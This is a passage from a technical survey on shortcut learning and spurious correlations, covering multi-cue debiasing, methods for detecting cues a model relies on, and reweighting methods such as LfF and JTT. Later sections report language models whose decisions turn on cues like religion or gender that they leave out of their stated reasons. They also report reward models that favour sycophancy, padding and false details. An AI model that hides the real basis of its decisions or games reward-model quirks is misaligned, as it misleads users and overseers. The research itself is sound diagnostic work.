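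The method in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* edits the training pictures differently for each known cue and trains a separate last layer on each kind of edit. Another classifier weights each layer's output for each picture. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no bias labels, but the developer has to know which kinds of cue to edit.

### When correcting one cue breaks a group

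The two cues in UrbanCars are independent within each class, so the second object still matches the class 95% of the time after samples are reweighted by background. The extra errors must therefore have a cause other than a stronger correlation between the second object and the class in the dataset.

Alavi identifies one by extending the log-odds model to several bias cues. If the cues err independently of each other once the label is fixed, their log-odds add up. A cue that points to the right label adds its log-odds s to the classifier's margin, and a cue that points to the wrong label subtracts it. Alavi calls a cue covered if training has randomized it, so that it agrees with the label half the time. Its log-odds are then zero, and it drops out of the sum. For pictures whose task cue points to the right label, the margin is

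$$M = s_{\text{task}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agreeing}}} s_j - \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{disagreeing}}} s_j$$

The classifier is right exactly when M is positive. Alavi proves that the same rule holds for the maximum-margin classifier on noise-free data, where s is now the squared strength of a cue in the input.

One of Alavi's simulated examples has a task cue that is right 80% of the time and three bias cues, here called A, B and C, that are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their log-odds are 1.39 for the task cue and 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41 for the bias cues. The rule gives these margins:

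| Cues that disagree with the label | Nothing covered | A covered | A and B covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| B and C | 1.93 | −1.01 | 0.98 |
| A and B | −3.15 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| A, B and C | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Look at the first row. With nothing covered, the classifier gets these pictures right, but only because A happens to agree with the label and outvotes B. Covering A removes this accidental support, and B wins. In general, covering a cue j turns a group from right to wrong if and only if j agrees with the label in that group and

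$$0 < M \le s_j$$

where M is the margin before covering. In the first row, M is 2.74 and $s_A$ is 2.94, so the group breaks. The same thing can happen in UrbanCars when the second object is wrong and the background is right: a model that has stopped using the background has one cue fewer to set against the misleading object.

The worst group, where every uncovered cue disagrees with the label, can't lose support in this way. Its margin is $s_{\text{task}}$ minus the sum of the uncovered $s_j$. Covering another cue removes a term from that sum, so the margin can only rise, and worst-group accuracy never falls as a developer covers more cues. This fits the UrbanCars table, where partial labels always helped when both cues were wrong.

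Even with that guarantee, the number of failing groups can rise. In the example with three cues, the classifier fails on two of the eight groups with nothing covered, on four with A covered, and on none with A and B covered. Covering only A improves the worst margin but doubles the number of failing groups, and worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Whether the new model is better depends on how often each group comes up in use.

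C can stay uncovered because its log-odds of 0.41 are too small to outweigh the task cue's 1.39. All groups are safe once the task cue outweighs the uncovered cues combined, and covering the strongest cues first is the quickest way to reach that point. This requires knowing which cues are strong, and Alavi also proposes a procedure to identify them from a trained model.

### From edited pictures to weights

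Alavi randomizes cues by editing images, for example by putting a bird on a randomly chosen background, and not by reweighting. In the logistic model, exact reweighting yields the same training distribution. Let $z_i$ record whether cue i agrees with the label, and let $P_i(z_i)$ be the probability of that outcome, with the task cue included among the cues. Because the cues are independent given the label, the probability of a combination is a product. Weighting each sample by $\tfrac{1}{2}/P_j(z_j)$ then gives

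$$\frac{1/2}{P_j(z_j)}\,\prod_i P_i(z_i) = \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i\neq j} P_i(z_i)$$

The right-hand side is the distribution after replacing cue j with a coin flip, so everything the logistic model implies about edits, including the broken groups, also applies to weights.

The equation holds only if cue j is sometimes wrong and the cues meet the independence assumption. The cat dataset violates that assumption because dogs and humans never appear together in it, which is why weights for one cue also changed the other. The equation also assumes unlimited data and a model on which weights have a lasting effect, which excludes the maximum-margin case, where they have none.

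Editing has a large advantage over reweighting when data is limited, because it produces new pictures. Reweighting samples to correct for a cue that is right with probability ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 4ρ(1−ρ), which is 0.19 when ρ is 95%. The 8,000 pictures in UrbanCars would have an effective sample size of 1,520 after correcting for one cue and about 289 after correcting for both.

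A developer can also cover a cue partially. When Alavi edited only half of the training inputs in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the covered cues kept some of their influence. A cue that is right 95% of the time in the unedited half and 50% of the time in the edited half is right 72.5% of the time overall, so its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.97. Weights smaller than the exact ones should work similarly, with less benefit for groups where the cue is wrong and less harm to groups that depended on it.

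### Tests with two, four and eight cues

To test the rule on photographs, Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two bias cues. The background matched the bird 95% of the time, and a semi-transparent watermark matched it 90%. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these pictures used both cues. Its accuracy on the worst group, where both cues were wrong, was 66.5%. Covering the background raised this to 93.4%, covering the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%.

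Two of the groups lost accuracy along the way, as the theory predicts:

| | Watermark wrong, background right | Background wrong, watermark right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 97.3 | 91.9 |
| Only the other cue covered | 93.5 | 86.2 |
| Both covered | 98.4 | 98.6 |

The drops of 3.8 and 5.7 points are small compared with the gain in the worst group. The accuracies also agree with the theory. Once the background is covered, it shouldn't matter whether it is right or wrong, so pictures with only the watermark wrong should be as hard as pictures with both cues wrong. Accuracy on these two groups was 93.5% and 93.4%, respectively. With the watermark covered, accuracy was 86.2% on pictures with only the background wrong and 85.8% on pictures with both cues wrong.

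Edits can also damage the task cue. Alavi simulated this by replacing the bird with one of the other class in some pictures while keeping the old label. With only the background covered, a 5% share of such pictures reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the logistic model, these errors lower the log-odds of the task cue, making it weaker relative to the uncovered watermark. The formula for how many errors a model can tolerate initially gave a limit of 10% for this case, which was too high. Alavi then accounted for only about a fifth of the birds being waterbirds, which lowered the limit to 3%. Because this correction was made after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence for the theory than the signs of the group changes.

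The four-cue test used pictures of cats and dogs with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each matching the animal 95% of the time. Alavi trained a small network from scratch five times for each of the 16 possible sets of covered cues. With no cues covered, the network was 99.2% accurate on data like the training set and 0.0% accurate on the worst group. With all four cues covered, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%. The worst group's margin rose every time Alavi covered one more cue.

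There are 512 combinations of a set of already covered cues, one further cue to cover, and a group to test. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. Covering a cue that agreed with the label while at least one uncovered cue disagreed lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average, far more than on Waterbirds. The animals are hard for this network to recognise, so it relied more on the other cues.

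Groups in which every cue that disagreed with the label was already covered lost 8.5 points on average when Alavi covered another cue, mostly when it was the last one. The rule predicted no harm, because the remaining cues and the task cue should all point to the right label. But the network misreads the animal in some pictures, and the bias cues had been leading it to the right answer anyway. For the same reason, ordinary accuracy fell from 99.2% to 73.0% with all four cues covered, which is about as well as the network can do from the animals alone.

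Methods that use group labels did poorly in this test, with worst-group accuracy of 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR. If each of the four cues is wrong independently in 5% of pictures, the expected number of pictures with all four wrong is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05, so that group most likely contained no pictures to upweight.

For the eight-cue test, Alavi added four more cues and covered only the first four. Training the network to ignore those four made it worse at ignoring the other four. On pictures where only uncovered cues were wrong, accuracy was 42.4 points lower than with no cues covered. Of the 15 groups of such pictures, 11 got significantly worse and none improved.

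### Strong and weak cues

In the Waterbirds test, covering the background alone helped the worst group more than covering the watermark alone, so it matters which cue a developer corrects first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe cues like these as strong and weak shortcuts in *MiMu*. They trained image models on several versions of ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, adding backgrounds, watermarks or both to the objects. They tested the models on pictures with random backgrounds and watermarks. Models trained with backgrounds did worst, and models trained with watermarks did considerably better, so the background was the strong shortcut.

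Models trained with both cues usually scored between the two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the watermark had made the models rely less on the background. They warn that a developer who doesn't know which cue is strong may remove the weak one and make the model rely more on the strong one.

This differs from Alavi's explanation. In the additive rule, the influence of the background relative to the task cue is the same with or without a watermark, so removing the watermark lowers accuracy only for the groups it had helped. If cues compete for influence, removing one can also make the model rely more on the other. Accuracy would then fall on pictures where the other cue is wrong, even if the removed cue had not helped with them, so the worst group could lose accuracy too. The experiment in *MiMu* covers one pair of cues on one dataset, which is weak evidence for competition in general,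 but the UrbanCars gaps are compatible with both explanations. Accuracy by group can't distinguish them without a direct measurement of how much the model uses each cue.

Correcting one bias can introduce another. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a dataset in which every fish is in a fisherman's hands. Adding pictures of fish in water breaks the link with fishermen, but the model may then learn to recognise fish by the water. They suggest testing the model for a list of possible biases after each correction and adding pictures without the new bias, until the remaining shortcuts are harder to learn than the task. They note that this gives no guarantee, because the list may be incomplete. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* raises the same objection to the usual evaluations, which show that a model avoids the known bias cues but not that it uses the task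 cue instead.

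## Finding out which cues a trained model uses

Several methods measure a model's reliance on particular cues more directly than accuracy gaps like those on UrbanCars do. This section orders them by how much a developer must know beforehand, from tests of a suspected cue to searches that start with only a model and its data.

### Scoring the model against each cue

The simplest test, which Mucsányi and colleagues suggest, is to score the same predictions separately against the labels for each suspected cue. It requires labels for every suspected cue and a test set in which the cues are unrelated to each other. On Waterbirds, this means counting how often the prediction matches the bird and how often it matches the background. The model should score high on the cue it has learned and close to chance on the others.

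Most networks use a mixture of cues. Suppose half of the test pictures are on-diagonal, and a model gets 98% of these right but only 70% of the off-diagonal ones. It scores 84% against the bird labels and 64% against the background labels. With a for on-diagonal accuracy and c for off-diagonal accuracy, the two scores are

$$\text{score}_{\text{bird}} = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad \text{score}_{\text{background}} = \frac{a + (1-c)}{2}$$

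The difference is c − ½. On-diagonal pictures raise both scores equally, so the comparison depends only on the off-diagonal ones. Even a large test set may have very few of those.

Off-diagonal pictures may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, like Singh and colleagues' skateboards without riders.

### Changing one cue at a time

A counterfactual test avoids this problem by comparing each picture with an edited copy. The developer can edit either the task cue or the bias cue, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the two edits test different things.

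The first test erases the task cue, here the bird, from every picture. If accuracy hardly drops, the model must be using something other than the bird. This shows that a bias exists, but not whether it comes from the water, the horizon or a photographer's tag, because all of them are still there. The second test keeps the bird and replaces the water with forest. If accuracy drops, the model relied on the background, because nothing else changed.

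A person can reverse the sentiment of a review by changing a few words, such as by hinting at sarcasm or turning a fact into something the reviewer had hoped for. If a model's sentiment score stays the same after the edit, the model isn't responding to the overall meaning, but the edit doesn't show which words it responds to instead.

The log-odds model shows what each test can miss. If the bird has log-odds of 2.2 and the background 2.9, an on-diagonal picture has a margin of 5.1. Erasing the bird lowers the margin to 2.9, so the prediction doesn't change. Swapping the background lowers it to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the prediction flips. Now suppose two bias cues with log-odds of 1.45 each replace the background. Erasing the bird still leaves 2.9, but swapping one bias cue only lowers the margin to 2.2, so the prediction doesn't flip even though the model relies on both cues.

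Alavi had this problem with the eight-cue pictures of cats and dogs. A test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven cues outweighed the edited one. A test that measured the change in the model's score found all eight. If each cue is right 95% of the time and the animal 73% of the time, the log-odds model gives a margin of 24.6 when everything agrees. Reversing one cue lowers the margin to 18.7, a clear drop in the score but far from enough to change the prediction.

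The more sensitive test needs a better control because almost any large edit moves the score a little. Alavi first compared each suspicious edit with harmless changes to the pixels. With that control, the test also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, which were edits of the same kind that should have made no difference, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When Alavi used placebos as the control instead, the test produced no false confirmations and still confirmed all the first-round findings. Alavi made this change after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

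### Cues that have labels but are hard to edit

Pasting a new background behind a bird is easy, but making an ultrasound image look as if it came from another scanner is much harder. Two studies from December 2025 test for such cues without editing anything, though both need labels for the suspected cue.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) compares the directions in which two classifiers read the same features. The input is a trained network and a set of images with labels for, say, the scanner. The researchers freeze the network's features and train a new final layer to predict the scanner from them. They project the weights of both final layers onto the directions that explain 99% of the variation in the features, then compute the cosine between the weight vector $w_i$ for class i of the main task and the vector $v_j$ for scanner j:

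$$\cos_{ij} = \frac{w_i \cdot v_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

A value near zero suggests that the two predictions use different features. Weight vectors from unrelated tasks gave a narrow range of values around zero, which served as the baseline.

The main test used a network that recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows: head, abdomen, femur or thorax. Its features contained plenty of information about the scanner, which the new layer identified with an AUROC of 91.4% (guessing gives 50%). But the weights for the body parts were almost perpendicular to those for the scanners.

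To check that the method would detect a real bias, the researchers discarded images until most pictures of each body part came from one scanner, for example 700 of 1,000 head images. The cosines rose on this set but stayed within the baseline range on a control set with 300 images for every combination of body part and scanner. The network's ordinary accuracy was about the same on both sets, so it would not have revealed the bias.

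However, a cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because two classifiers with perpendicular weights can still give closely related outputs if they use different features that vary together in the data.

The other study, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), compares attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It uses three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data balanced for the suspected attribute, and one trained to predict the attribute. The method divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution in each image, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. If the tested model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more closely than the balanced model would lead one to expect, the tested model is probably using the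 attribute. The method outputs correlations with significance tests and a map of the regions responsible.

On celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations were stable across repeated training runs and varied with how strongly the attribute predicted the label in the training data. Damping the suspicious regions during inference also reduced the gap for the worst group. Achara and colleagues say the evidence is still correlational, because two models can focus on the same region for different reasons.

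### Searching without a list

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular cue can start with the model's mistakes, because a misleading cue tends to cause errors on many of the pictures that share it. Domino, a method from 2022, looks for groups of such errors in a space that represents both pictures and text, so it can describe each group in words. Bias-to-Text extracts keywords for each class from captions, then uses CLIP to compare how well each keyword fits the misclassified pictures and the correctly classified ones. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) captions only a selection of the training set, because captioning all of it takes a lot of computing.

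Their method takes a trained classifier and its data. For the class "waterbird", it collects pictures that the model correctly called waterbirds and pictures that it wrongly called waterbirds. In a model that relies on the background, the second set consists mostly of landbirds over water, so what the two sets share is the water. The steps are then:

1. Choose a representative subset of the correct pictures and have a multimodal language model caption them, along with the errors.
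2. Collect the words that occur in enough of the captions.
3. Convert the captions into vectors with a text encoder, and average them for each class.
4. Subtract the average over all classes, which removes whatever the whole dataset has in common.
5. Rank the words by how closely their vectors match the result, and drop words for the class itself.

The average in step 3 simplifies to

$$E(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{E}_{\text{correct}}(c) + \bar{E}_{\text{wrong}}(c)\right)$$

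so a handful of errors counts as much as all the selected correct pictures. Because a large network may have no training errors left by the end, Ciranni and colleagues search training data with the model as it was when it was most confident in its mistakes.

The output is a ranked list of words, and a person decides which of them are biases. The method recovered the known biases on standard test sets, but this is a fairly easy test because a reader who expects "water" will spot it in the list. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the method also separated classes with a bias from classes that the model got wrong for other reasons.

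Caption-based methods can also miss cues that the captions leave out. A captioner is unlikely to mention strips of repeated pixels at the edge of an aeroplane photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues found those strips with an automated analysis that grouped attribution maps instead of words. Salient ImageNet doesn't need captions either, because it inspects a network's internal features. People look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and judge whether the feature belongs to the object or is spurious.

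Another approach trains a second network to find the bias. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, this network, called the discoverer, receives pictures that all have the same label and splits them into two groups. Training rewards it for making the gap

$$\left|\bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_0\right|$$

as large as possible, where $\bar{P}_1$ and $\bar{P}_0$ are the classifier's average probabilities for the correct label in the two groups. A penalty for uneven groups keeps the discoverer from putting every picture on the same side. For a classifier that judges gender from faces, the discoverer found a split by the area of visible hair, which nobody had labelled.

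The discoverer only splits the pictures into two groups, so someone has to look at them and work out which cue separates them. There may be no single cue, because the largest possible gap between groups of equal size comes from sorting the pictures by the classifier's confidence, and pictures can be hard to classify for many unrelated reasons. Real bias groups are often uneven in size, and the penalty makes the discoverer less likely to find them.

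Alavi combines the search for cues with a counterfactual test. The method compares captions of pictures that the model got wrong, or nearly wrong, with captions of its most confident correct answers. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, and the method tests each one by editing images. On CelebA, the confirmed hypotheses included gender, the known bias cue, but an image generator then had to change the gender of a face without changing the hair colour. The gender edit failed a check in one run, and no edits were kept in the other two. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. Alavi attributes this to the image editor, not the search.

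### Explanations that miss unknown cues

Many developers look through explanations of individual predictions, hoping to notice something odd. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a cue in one class of each of three datasets: hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

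They then confirmed which models had learned it. A model counted as biased if adding the cue to pictures from which it had been absent moved more than 85% of the predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue. This gave them a known right answer against which to judge three kinds of explanation:

- attribution maps
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies
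- rankings of the training pictures that influenced a prediction most

When the researchers knew about the tag and showed the biased model X-rays that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted the tag. On the hand X-rays, maps from the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. (Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.) But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models, which ignored it, and these scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. With the blurred background, the maps failed even when the researchers knew what to look for.

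To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of biased and normal models on X-rays without the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for one mapping method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. They conclude that users can't rely on the maps for a warning. The three lower figures leave some room for doubt, because similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by the paper's scale, which means the maps did differ. But a user with a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and a difference between two maps isn't enough to identify the cue.

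The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others weren't. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Biased model, not told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
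| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw explanations were more wary of the biased model, but their median response of 3 was not a rejection. Only those who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the model, and someone has to name a concept before it can be scored.

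*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all. Both papers concern image classifiers and explanation methods from before 2023.

### Unknown biases in language models

For text, a language model can both propose cues and make the edits, so a broad search takes much less work. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this approach to look for cues that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. They tested seven language models from 2025 on decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions.

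Their procedure first shows a language model 30 of the inputs, drawn from ten clusters, without any of the decisions, and asks which attributes might affect the decision. For each attribute, a language model then writes two versions of every application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A check for unwanted side effects removed 42% of the candidate attributes.

The test looks only at applications where the two versions get different decisions. Let $D^+$ be the number accepted only with the attribute and $D^-$ the number accepted only without it. Among n applications, the effect is

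$$\Delta = \frac{D^+ - D^-}{n}$$

If the attribute has no influence, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, measures how unlikely the observed imbalance would be in that case. The significance threshold becomes stricter as more attributes are tested. The procedure then drops attributes that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

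Adding a sentence about a minority religion to loan applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Over 2,500 applications, about 93 more decisions changed in favour of the minority religion than against it. The model mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In the rest, it explained its opposite decisions by describing the same debts differently.

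In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, by about 3 to 5 points. Earlier researchers, working by hand, had found gender and race effects on the same applications. The search also found cues they had not listed. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points, although the job didn't require Spanish. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 27B favoured proficient English by 4.8 points and a formal tone by 4.4.

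To measure how much the procedure misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a bias secretly, in 40 variations. The procedure detected the bias in 34 (85%) and identified its direction correctly each time. It missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of the bias. In another 40 cases the model stated its bias openly, and the procedure filtered out every one, as intended. Repeated runs on one model didn't always find the same cues. All five runs found gender, and four found English proficiency.

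A developer who wants to correct a model would also list the biases openly stated in its output, since a cue still affects the model's decisions when its use is disclosed.

### Unknown biases in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards what people prefer. If the reward model favours a superficial cue, the language model can learn to produce it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked five strong reward models for known problems and found that they still favoured length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and new biases related to the order of the answers.

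Counterfactual tests of reward models depend on rewriting responses, and a rewriter asked to shorten a response may also tidy its grammar. *RATE* corrects for such side effects by rewriting twice. It compares the shortened response with one that has been shortened and then lengthened again. Both have passed through the rewriter, so the comparison cancels some of the changes that the rewriter makes to everything.

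Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for biases that nobody has listed. They define the strength of a reward model's preference for an attribute A as the average difference in score between responses with and without it:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

Here x is the user's request, and the two responses y are as similar as possible except for A. A strong language model judges the same pairs. The attribute counts as a bias if the reward model prefers the response with it and the judge prefers the response without it more than half of the time.

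The search begins with a language model that reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests attributes that seem to earn high ones. The procedure measures each attribute, keeps those the reward model favors most and the judge favors least, and asks for variations on them to test in turn. In the final tests, three language models do the rewriting, so that one model's quirks are less likely to be mistaken for a bias.

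Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidates across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them replicated on new data for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. In a follow-up test on made-up events, adding false details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

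Whether all ten are faults is partly a matter of opinion. One is suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice.

The results also depended heavily on the type of request. Putting the answer in a list barely changed the score across a broad mixture of requests (0.02), but raised it by 2.30 for how-to questions. A test on the wrong sample of requests can therefore miss a strong bias.

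*RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 pairs of responses to identify six suspect preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which internal features a reward model is sensitive to, then adjusts the model's final layer so that it relies on them less. This raised scores on three robustness tests by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points across five reward models. The gains are indirect evidence that the models had been using those features.

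### Cues that nobody proposes

A good counterfactual test can show that a given model's output changes with a specific cue on a specific kind of input. But a person, a captioning model or a language model must first propose the cue. Arcuschin and colleagues note that this limits any automatic search for hypotheses. Mucsányi and colleagues write that no general technique produces a complete list of the cues a model uses.

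Which cues get onto the list depends partly on chance. The search by Wang and colleagues arrived at triple spaces because one of the sampled responses contained a typing error. The search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward model's score, then doubled words, which lowered it further, and then extra spacing, which raised it.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest also asking people who know the field for candidate cues. For instance, a radiologist may know that one hospital puts a tag on its X-rays, a cue that a language model reading patient records would be unlikely to propose.

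## Taking weights from a model's own errors

A developer can use a biased model's mistakes to identify the bias, or to set sample weights directly. Many of the samples the model gets wrong are off-diagonal, meaning they don't follow the spurious correlation, so a developer can up-weight the mistakes without knowing what the bias is. Two methods, from 2020 and 2021, set weights this way. Newer methods outperform both, but most still build on the same idea.

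### Learning from Failure

The method in *Learning from Failure*, LfF for short, trains two networks side by side on the same batches of data. The first should learn the bias cue and nothing else. Its loss on a sample is

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, the gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by $p^q$, which favours samples the network already gets right. Under cross-entropy, a sample with p = 0.01 pushes up the score of its label about ten times as hard as a sample with p = 0.9. With q = 0.5, the two push about equally hard. On-diagonal samples are far more numerous, so they then largely decide what the first network learns.

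The second network is the one that people will use. It trains on cross-entropy, with each sample weighted by

$$w(x) = \frac{\ell_1(x)}{\ell_1(x) + \ell_2(x)}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks. Suppose most 3s in Colored MNIST are red. The first network might soon have a loss of 0.01 on a red 3 and 4 on a green one. If the second network has a loss of 0.5 on both, the red 3 gets a weight of 0.02 and the green 3 gets 0.89.

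The table shows accuracy, in percent, on test images where every digit appears equally often in every colour.

| On-diagonal share in training | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |

When 99.5% of the 60,000 training digits have the colour paired with their class, only about 300 have a different colour. LfF did better than Group DRO at every setting, even though Group DRO used the colour labels.

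The unusual loss is essential. When the researchers trained the first network with plain cross-entropy at a share of 99%, the second network scored 49.9%, no better than ERM. With plain cross-entropy, the first network also learns some of the digits, and by the end it classifies about half of the off-diagonal samples correctly, so its losses no longer distinguish them from the other samples.

### Just Train Twice

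Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplified this to two separate runs. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs T.
2. Collect the training samples that it misclassifies (the error set).
3. Copy each sample in the error set λ times.
4. Train a new network by ERM on the enlarged dataset.

The limit on T stops the first network from memorising the training set, which would leave the error set empty. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues settled on 60 epochs and 100 copies, together with strong L2 regularization. For CelebA, they chose one epoch and 50 copies. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

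| | ERM | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

Liu and colleagues also used the true groups to check what was in the error set. For Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of it. From these figures and the rates they give for the other groups, one can work out roughly how many pictures of each kind JTT copied:

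| Group | Training pictures | In the error set | Total after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

More than half of the error set is on-diagonal, because waterbirds are the rarer class and the first network misses many of them even on water. Copying the error set still nearly removes the correlation. The share of waterbirds rises from 1.6% to about 56% among land backgrounds and falls from 85.2% to about 67% among water backgrounds. The on-diagonal waterbirds help balance the classes, and when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7%.

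The particular pictures in JTT's error set hardly matter. Replacing each one with a random picture from the same group still gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%. So JTT seems to work because it roughly balances the groups, not because the first network picks out especially instructive pictures.

Keeping the error set fixed matters. In one variant, Liu and colleagues updated it during the second run, using the second network's latest mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs, but 77.1% with one every 10. One likely reason for the drop is that as the second network gets better at off-diagonal samples, its remaining mistakes have less to do with the background.

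### When the bias isn't what the network learns first

LfF and JTT both assume that a network learns the bias cue before the task cue, but *Learning from Failure* itself includes a case where this is false. With digits as the labels, colour as the bias cue and an on-diagonal share of 99%, ordinary training reached 50.3% accuracy on unbiased test images, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. With colour as the label and digit shape as the bias cue, ordinary training reached 99.97%, compared with 100% after unbiased training, although the correlation in the dataset was just as strong.

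Colour is the easier cue in both cases. When it is also the task cue, the first network learns the task, and its few mistakes contain no information about shape. LfF should do little harm here, because ordinary training already works. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Samples Speak* that methods that treat the simpler feature as the bias fail when the task changes from digits to colours. Such a method would discourage the model from using the cue that people want it to use.

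The problem is worse when the task cue is noisier. Suppose the labels record colour, but bad lighting in some pictures means colour gives the right label only 90% of the time. Shape, the bias cue, gives the right label 95% of the time, and the two cues' errors are independent. If the first network learns colour because it is easier, its mistakes are the badly lit pictures. Giving them a weight of 9 makes colour right only half the time in the weighted data. In Alavi's log-odds model, colour's log-odds then fall to zero while shape's stay at 2.9, so the second network learns to rely on shape alone.

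The methods also depend on there being a bias to correct. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares LfF with ERM on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each of ten kinds of object usually comes with its own type of image damage, such as blur or noise. When 20% of the training images had a type of damage other than the usual one for their object, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 59.8% for LfF and 59.5% for ERM. At 50%, LfF was 11 points behind. When object and damage were unrelated, LfF scored 63.4% and ERM 76.0%. A developer who applies LfF as a precaution could lose a good deal of accuracy if the data has little or no bias.

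### Hard, rare and mislabelled samples

A network can give a label a low probability because the image is off-diagonal, like a gull in the forest, or hard to see, like a gull half hidden by reeds. The species may also be rare, with only three photographs, or the annotator may have made a mistake, such as labelling a sparrow in the forest "waterbird". The first network may get all four wrong, and JTT would then copy each equally often.

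Copying hard or rare pictures may do some good, but copying mislabelled ones teaches the second network the mistake. A few labelling errors are enough to cause trouble. If 1% of the labels in Colored MNIST were wrong, about 600 digits would be mislabelled, twice the number of off-diagonal digits when 99.5% are on the diagonal.

Jung and colleagues approach the problem from research on finding mislabelled samples, where a standard tool is self-influence. It estimates how much the loss on a sample would rise if training left that sample out:

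$$I(x) = g^\top H^{-1} g$$

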